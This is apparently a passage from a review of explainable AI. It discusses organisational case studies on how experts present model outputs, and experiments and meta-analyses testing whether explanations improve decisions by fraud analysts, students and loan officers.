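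That lasted until a manager called a sorter to ask why the machine had rejected so many seeds from one batch. The sorter hesitated, glanced at the graph and said it was probably discoloration. Later that week, the manager complained in a team meeting that "colour" was not enough to decide where to send the seed. Managers needed to know the specific defects, because a batch that does badly in one country may do well in another.

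The sorters meanwhile worked with the machines every day and began to notice recurring patterns in the images, such as slight differences in texture or internal structure. They discussed these patterns with each other and ran small research projects to learn how they related to results in the field. Uneven chlorophyll, for example, can be a sign that seeds will germinate unevenly. The sorters started showing managers the images and asking where a batch was going and what mattered to the buyer. These conversations turned into weekly meetings, and the sorters eventually trained supply chain staff to read the images too.

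The new explanations were far more useful, and managers came to the sorters when they were unsure about a batch. But Mayer and colleagues report no test of whether the model relied on the patterns the sorters described. Field results can show that uneven chlorophyll predicts uneven plants, but not that the model rejected a seed because of its chlorophyll, since the model might have used another feature that usually occurs with uneven chlorophyll.

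The sorters' explanations still deserve more trust than the consultants', because the sorters compared what they saw with results in the field. The researchers in Oh's pancreatic example made a similar check when they went back to the tissue.

Managers also used the sorters' explanations to answer complaints from buyers. A manager could call a sorter, ask what the images showed and give the buyer that account as proof that the seed was good. Sometimes the company refused a refund, saying the buyer had not looked after the seed properly. The buyer had not seen the analysis and had an opposing interest, so an explanation that was useful to the manager may have worked against the buyer.

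### Recruiters who displayed the scores

The recruiters started from a weaker position. They chose candidates for interviews with senior managers, who often complained about the choices and believed their own business experience made them better judges. These complaints mattered because the firm evaluated recruiters partly on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

In mid-2018, the firm introduced a tool that predicted candidates' suitability from statistical links between personality traits and employees' performance. Recruiters now received a prediction for each candidate instead of CVs and letters, and clicked a button to reject those below a set threshold.

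The recruiters put the tool's output into their presentations. One introduced a candidate by saying that she had "a super good AI score" and pointing out traits in a word cloud. They hoped that data would persuade managers who did not respect their opinions, and at first it did. But the recruiters didn't know what the output meant. One couldn't tell whether the word cloud showed a candidate's strongest or weakest traits.

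Starting in 2019, managers asked questions that the recruiters could not answer well. One manager wanted to know whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. When told it was low, he asked why and said he could not interpret the score without a reference point. The recruiters had been passing on the tool's exact output, which explained very little.

In late 2019, they began a four-month project with the AI developers to redesign the output. The new report described each score in writing and included a chart comparing the candidate's traits with those of high- and low-performing employees. It also highlighted unusually high or low traits and suggested interview questions about them. Managers liked the report and used it. Some told candidates that the AI had rated them low on "openness to experience" and asked for an example of a time they had left their comfort zone. Another manager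 was unsure about a candidate's motivation but wanted to hire her, partly because her score was the highest in the group.

The report looked neutral, but the recruiters had written the descriptions and chosen the employees used for comparison. The comparison also does not show why the tool selected anyone, because a candidate can resemble the firm's best employees in a trait that did not influence the prediction. Managers who treated the report as the AI's view of a candidate were reading a mixture of the model's output and the recruiters' choices, and the report did not distinguish between them.

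Mayer and colleagues worry that this will harm the recruiters in the long run, because their contribution is invisible. It could also harm managers and candidates. If the recruiters chose a poor comparison group, a manager could easily overlook the mistake because the report seemed to come straight from the data.

### Why the three groups behaved differently

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two features of the relationship between the people giving and receiving explanations. Experts whose listeners respected their knowledge hid the tool's output, while experts whose listeners doubted their knowledge showed it. Experts who kept meeting the same people improved their explanations, while those who rarely saw a customer twice did not.

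This fits Miller's claim that explanation is social, and it gives companies a practical reason to collect feedback from the people who receive explanations. However, the three cases do not cover all four combinations of the two features, because none involved a group whose knowledge people doubted and whom they met only once.

The cases also differed in how soon a bad explanation caused trouble. A supply chain manager who sends seed to the wrong country will hear from the buyer. A senior manager soon has to interview the candidate. At the bank, a refused customer never finds out whether the consultant's reason was true, and if he is refused elsewhere, he will probably not come back to say so. This lack of feedback could explain the bank's lack of improvement at least as well as the number of meetings does.

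The study is also limited by its focus on authority, meaning whether listeners accept what an expert presents. It defines "explaining practices" as activities that aim to make people understand and accept AI decisions, but an explanation can lead people to accept a decision they don't understand. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) see the same risk in the whole field, arguing in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* that one function of explainable AI is to absorb criticism and outside demands so that people accept AI more easily. The recruiters are a small example, since their managers became easier to convince without learning what the model had done.

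### Partial reasons in three public and private projects

An explanation can tell part of the truth in many ways, without inventing a reason or describing the whole model. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, studied three projects whose teams had to choose among these ways: two at Australian public agencies and one at an American conglomerate. They held 15 interviews between 2019 and 2022, mostly with developers and managers, and collected documents and screenshots.

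A state tax agency wanted to identify people at risk of falling behind with their land tax. Its system combined a neural network with a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees. According to the data scientist, the team "mash the two results together" but take the reasons from the forest, because it can show which inputs mattered most. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues present this as evidence that an organisation can improve explainability without giving up performance.

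It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forest's reasons describe only part of the system. Suppose a lender averaged the scores of two such models, and the forest gave the refused applicant 45 points while the network gave him 75. His average would be 60, and the lender would refuse him. But the lender's explanation would come from the forest, which on its own would have approved him. That explanation could describe the forest accurately and still miss the reason for the refusal. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report how often the agency's two models disagreed.

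The tax agency did learn something useful from the project. Many people under 35 had ignored repeated letters, and the agency realised that they might be willing to pay but had not updated their addresses. It switched to email, and more of them paid on time. As with the seeds, the agency could act on the discovery because it was about people, not the model.

A hospital project used AI to look for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency patients. The team began with logistic regression and moved to more complex models. When an opaque model performed notably better, they tried to add a linear approximation of it. At first, they also withheld some of the complexity from clinicians, such as inputs that affect the risk only in combination. "We didn't want to overwhelm them with that complexity from the start," the data science lead said. The team planned to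 add it as trust grew.

Omitting a factor from an explanation is more defensible than inventing one, but it can still mislead. If the lender told the applicant only that low income and high debt had each raised his score, this would be true, but he would not know that the combination had added another 20 points. In the hospital, a nurse who sees a patient's slightly raised pulse but not the combination that makes it dangerous might dismiss a correct alert. The study cannot show whether this happened, because the tool had only completed a pilot and the study included no nurses. A simplified explanation should at least indicate that other factors exist. The hospital's design partly did this by letting staff click on a patient to see all the factors behind a prediction.

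The American conglomerate used AI to check whether contractors' written policies met its safety rules. Its tool showed reviewers whether each requirement was satisfied and highlighted the shortest passages behind that assessment. In an early test, an expert who had helped write the criteria disagreed with the tool, but accepted being wrong after a data scientist pointed out that the document covered the requirement in different words.

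For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether the model had relied on the highlighted passage, because the expert could read the passage in the document. But the conglomerate's data scientists also used reviewers' corrections to retrain the model. If they wanted to find out why it kept misreading a certain kind of document, a passage the model had not used would mislead them.

### Truth about the model and truth about the case

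These examples suggest that the definitions conflict less than they seem to, once we know what the recipient is asking about. Rudin's definition concerns the model, but the supply chain managers mostly had questions about the world. They wanted to know how a batch of seed would grow, and a well-tested answer was enough for them to choose a destination, even if it did not describe what the model had done.

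The sorters did not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for explaining the model, because they could not trace its steps. But they had given the managers a good explanation according to Nyrup and Robinson's approach. Both verdicts are reasonable, and they become a problem only if someone takes the managers' satisfaction as proof that the company understands its model. One sorter said that sorters were responsible for validating the models when buyers complained, and for that they did need to know what the model was responding to.

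The bank's customers wanted to know why the model had refused them and what they might do about it. General facts about credit can't answer this, because another bank's model might have accepted the same person. In this case, a pragmatist who takes the customer's purpose seriously must also require the explanation to be faithful to the model, at least for the parts of the decision that the customer would act on or dispute. The reasons the consultants invented don't meet this requirement, even if their terms are familiar.

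The study also did not include the job applicants whom the tool had filtered out. Recruiters gave managers explanations about candidates who had got through, and managers mainly wanted to know what those candidates were like. The applicants who were filtered out would have had more reason to ask what the tool did with their answers.

People do not always need a full account of the model to act on an explanation, since a single true counterfactual may be enough. Faithfulness in this sense rules out only false statements about the decision and reasons taken from a part of the system that did not determine it.

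Somebody also has to check whether the explanation matches what the model did, since the recipient usually can't. Mayer and colleagues do not report that anyone at the three organisations did this. At the bank, if the page gave low income as the reason, a simple first check might have been to enter a higher income, leave everything else unchanged and run the tool again. A different decision would have shown that income mattered. If the decision stayed the same, the page could still have been right, because the customer might have had several problems at once, but the consultant would have had reason not to tell him that a higher income was all he needed.

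## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can match the model exactly without changing anyone's decisions. Companies and regulators usually want explanations because they hope these will lead people to trust a good system, catch its mistakes or treat applicants more fairly. Some people doubt that explanations achieve much of this, and researchers have begun to test their effects in controlled experiments.

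### The sceptics' case

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise a pattern of reasoning that they find, mostly unstated, in many papers. The reasoning is that a model lacks some quality, such as explainability, that an algorithm supplies this quality by producing an explanation, and that the explanation then leads to a goal, such as trust. But few authors define the quality, and its connection to the goal is not obvious. A loan officer may understand the lender's table fully and still fail to convince the applicant that the refusal was justified. The applicant may also trust the lender without any explanation, because it has a good reputation or its past decisions turned out well. Explainability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for trust, and a company that wants trust should state that goal and measure whether it has been met.

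Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues also argue that current algorithms answer far fewer questions than people ask. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, describes a user called Alice who asks seven questions about her spam filter, including why it disagrees with her about a message and what distinguishes spam from normal email. They conclude that the algorithms address only one of the seven, how the filter tells spam from normal email. On their account, the algorithms do this by representing the model as a simple function of attributes people can understand, such as the sender's address. This account is too strict, because a counterfactual can tell a refused loan applicant what would have got him the loan without representing the whole model as a simple function.

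The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is only "a means to an end", and that researchers should look for other means too. For example, a lender worried about bias can test for it without explaining any decision, by comparing approval rates between groups or by changing one detail in an application to see whether the decision changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which quotes Krishnan, draws the milder conclusion that whoever provides an explanation should specify its topic, recipient and goal. Hullman, Guo and Ustun, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, want to state the goal in terms of statistical decision theory, which means listing the possible decisions and what each would be worth in each possible situation.

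The ethicist Alex John London argues that proven accuracy may matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. If a trial showed that patients also did better when doctors used a diagnostic model, hospitals that waited to use it until someone could explain it might be harming their patients.

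A reply from 2025 is that doctors can engage critically with a model only if they know the reasons for its results. An accuracy figure is an average across patients, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether her patient is an exception. If she knows that the model relied on a high temperature, she can discount its result for a patient who has just had a hot bath.

Both sides can cite the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A trial that followed patients could have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after some people with asthma had gone without treatment. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem before any patient was at risk.

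The sceptics' argument is weaker for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, because he can't learn from an approval rate or an accuracy figure why the lender refused him. It is much stronger when an explanation is meant to help a loan officer, doctor or analyst make a better decision, because an experiment can show whether the explanation helps.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

An experiment on whether explanations improve decisions has to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers would have attributed the predictions' benefit to the explanations.

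Two studies made this comparison with professionals working on real transactions. A large online retailer used a model to score each purchase's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved most purchases that scored under 500 and rejected those over 617, and analysts reviewed most of those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three of these analysts reviewed past purchases whose outcome was known. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six inputs that had raised or lowered the score most, according to LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter.

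In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, showing them purchases they had not seen before.

| What the analysts saw | Jesus: accuracy (%) | Jesus: seconds per case | Amarasinghe: accuracy (%) | Amarasinghe: revenue lost (%) | Amarasinghe: seconds per case |
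|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

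In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the later experiment, which was closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the real fraud rate of 15 per cent, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. They also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could in their jobs. They used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300, and added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing useless inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

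Their main measure was money. For a $100 order, they counted the following amounts:

- An honest order that goes through is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases.
- A fraudulent order that goes through costs $300.
- Blocking an honest order costs $80, because the retailer has an even chance of losing the sale and a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 in future purchases.

The share of revenue lost is then

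total cost of wrong decisions / total worth of all honest orders.

With this design, the score no longer harmed accuracy. It also saved 28 seconds per case. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts passing on fewer cases, since each case passed on counted as an extra ten minutes. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce losses, and they made the analysts 6 to 16 seconds slower. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones. Analysts nevertheless felt surer with real explanations. They were certain of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

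The fraud rate probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right 50 per cent of the time in Jesus and colleagues' sample, but 85 per cent of the time at the real fraud rate, a higher accuracy than any in the table. Analysts who knew from experience that fraud is uncommon would tend to approve doubtful purchases, and they would make many more mistakes by doing so in a sample that was half fraudulent. But if all orders were the same size, approving everything at the real rate would lose about 13 per cent of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

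Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. The new measure cannot fully explain the result, because explanations did not raise ordinary accuracy either. Both experiments also ran the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. They tested only lists of important inputs, on cases where the model's predictions were uncertain, with three analysts. But the company had only those three analysts for this work, so the second experiment is unusually good evidence about that one workplace.

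### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing figure in a pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

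In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI answered six correctly. A student who always copied the AI would therefore have scored 60 per cent. Students without help scored 24.6 per cent, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities made no significant difference.

Cohen and colleagues also split accuracy into two parts. *Agreement* is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right, and *recovery* is how often they reject a wrong answer and find the right one. Because the AI was right six times in ten,

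accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery.

Recovery matters most to anyone who hopes that explanations will expose a model's mistakes. Students who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw its probability for each option. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), so they may be due to chance.

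The third experiment used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It had 80 students in four groups, and the AI was again right six times in ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement (%) | Recovery (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Its probability for each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
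| A language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The language model's explanations helped a great deal. Only the students who read them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time, and even they missed more than half of its errors. The paper reports identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in recovery. One of them is probably a misprint, so the recovery result should be read with some caution.

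This result fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the text of the question, but matching a verbal description to a pattern of shapes is harder. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why probabilities did not help on the LSAT.

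### The average across experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified cases, such as loan applications or images. He measured each effect as

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation.

People who saw a prediction and an explanation did clearly better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone (g = 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a little over one point. The average benefit was larger in studies with a high risk of bias (0.28) than in those with a low risk (0.05). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

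By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/g² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size g. For an effect as small as 0.09, that is almost 2,000 people per group. Cohen and colleagues found no difference on the visual puzzles, but their groups of 20 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger, so they may have missed a smaller one.

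A newer meta-analysis is tentatively more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Unlike Haag, who compares the same AI with and without explanations, this analysis compares different experiments. Those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. People working with AI also did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). In many of these tasks, letting the better one decide would have improved results more than helping them work together.

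An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, domain experts' median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with an unexplained AI. This also fits Fok and Weld's theory, because experts can inspect the place a heatmap points to. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, explanations of an AI's general logic made domain experts better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding which tasks to hand over to the AI. That benefit would not appear in an experiment where participants have to decide every case. But in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that AI recommendations with explanations can lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

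Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions averaged 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The task and whether the user can check the answer may matter more, but he could not test most such factors with his data.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

All these experiments showed people the explanation without giving them a choice. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let people choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, and they had access to an AI's prediction of each borrower's risk. Some earned a bonus if borrowers repaid the loans, while others had no stake in repayment.

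In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80 per cent of participants looked at the prediction when they had the choice, but only about 45 per cent looked at the explanation. Participants with a repayment bonus were keener to see predictions and more likely to avoid explanations, especially if they knew that an explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that highlighted fairness checks, participants with the bonus skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than those with neutral pay. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so the bonus had not simply made people too busy to read.

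Participants were more likely to overrule the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI had marked down women or borrowers who were not white. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal, because these decisions were fairer to borrowers but reduced the lender's expected profit.

Explanations do not always make decisions fairer. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used something correlated with that characteristic. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women. When the bias was indirect, their decisions also became more accurate, so an organisation that measured only accuracy would have considered the explanations a success.

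Chan's second experiment shows how an explanation could help an honest loan officer. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the AI had probably misjudged the borrower if the gap was the reason for the label, but might still be right if the reason was something else. Instead, the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the experimenter took them through this reasoning.

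The same reasoning applies to the refused applicant with 60 points. Suppose the loan officer knows that he starts a better-paid job next month. If she sees only the score, she cannot tell whether his new salary would matter. If she also knows that he would have scored 30 without the low income, she has a good reason to review the refusal. A laboratory experiment in which participants have only the information the model used would not measure this benefit, because they would have nothing to add.

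### What people ask for and what helps them

The table sets some requests from interviews beside the nearest experimental result.

| What people asked for | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| Reasons for a single result (users of IBM products, according to designers) | Attributions added little accuracy on average, and none for fraud analysts |
| Confidence in each prediction (development engineers at Infineon) | Probabilities brought no clear gain on puzzles or LSAT questions |
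| What would happen if an input changed (the same engineers) | Counterfactuals brought no gain in accuracy on average |
| Where to look for an error (process engineers at Infineon) | Heatmaps greatly reduced errors in a manufacturing task |
| A way to check an explanation against other data (fraud analysts) | No direct test |

One reason for the mismatch is the "why-not mentality" in interviews, where people can ask for an explanation without having to spend time on it. At work, explanations take time, and people may reasonably skip them if they expect little benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people would make fewer mistakes from over-relying on AI if engaging with an explanation took less effort or brought more benefit.

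People also judge explanations partly by how confident they feel, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Both the fraud analysts and the students with the visual puzzles became more confident without becoming more accurate. People in that position may sincerely tell an interviewer that explanations help.

Sometimes, however, the experiment tests something other than what people asked for. After their experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts, who wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data and wanted to know how accurate such explanations had been for earlier purchases. A list of six inputs gave them neither. Similarly, an applicant wants a counterfactual so that he can get a loan next year, and measuring its average effect on how accurately people classify cases doesn't show whether it helps him do so. Chan's participants also undervalued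 explanations that would have helped them, so people may have needs they don't mention in interviews.

### Studying one workplace both ways

Researchers rarely combine observation or interviews with an experiment on the same people. Zhang's thesis includes experiments on lay users and qualitative studies of domain experts, but the studies of experts cannot explain why the lay users behaved as they did. Amarasinghe and colleagues' interviews come closer to explaining participants' behavior. One analyst stopped reading explanations that made no sense and became faster, while another carefully double-checked them, a difference that the average time per case does not show. Some analysts also checked the explanations more thoroughly than they might have at work, which may explain part of the delay.

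A lender could go further by having researchers first spend some weeks watching loan officers, to learn which cases they find difficult and what they know about applicants that isn't in the model's data. The researchers would use this to design an explanation, and agree with the lender on how much weight to give each kind of mistake, counting the harm to people wrongly refused loans. They would then randomly assign applications to three conditions: the score alone, the score with the explanation, and the score with a sham explanation. Comparing the two explanations would show whether any benefit came from the content or just from having more to read.

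The hardest part of testing whether explanations improve loan decisions is finding out which decisions were right, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers could use old loans whose outcome is known, but loan officers could not talk to the applicants, and the sample would include only approved applicants. Alternatively, the lender could approve a small random share of borderline applicants and accept some losses.

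During the experiment, the researchers would keep watching some of the officers and later ask them about particular decisions. If the explanation made no difference, the researchers could then tell whether the officers had ignored it, misunderstood it or already known the information in it. The lender would need to change the officers' incentives if they had ignored it, or the wording if they had misunderstood it. If they had already known the information, the lender could stop showing officers the explanation. The researchers would measure the effect again after several months, because Zhang found that people were especially prone to rely too much on AI after using it repeatedly, which a test in the first week would miss.
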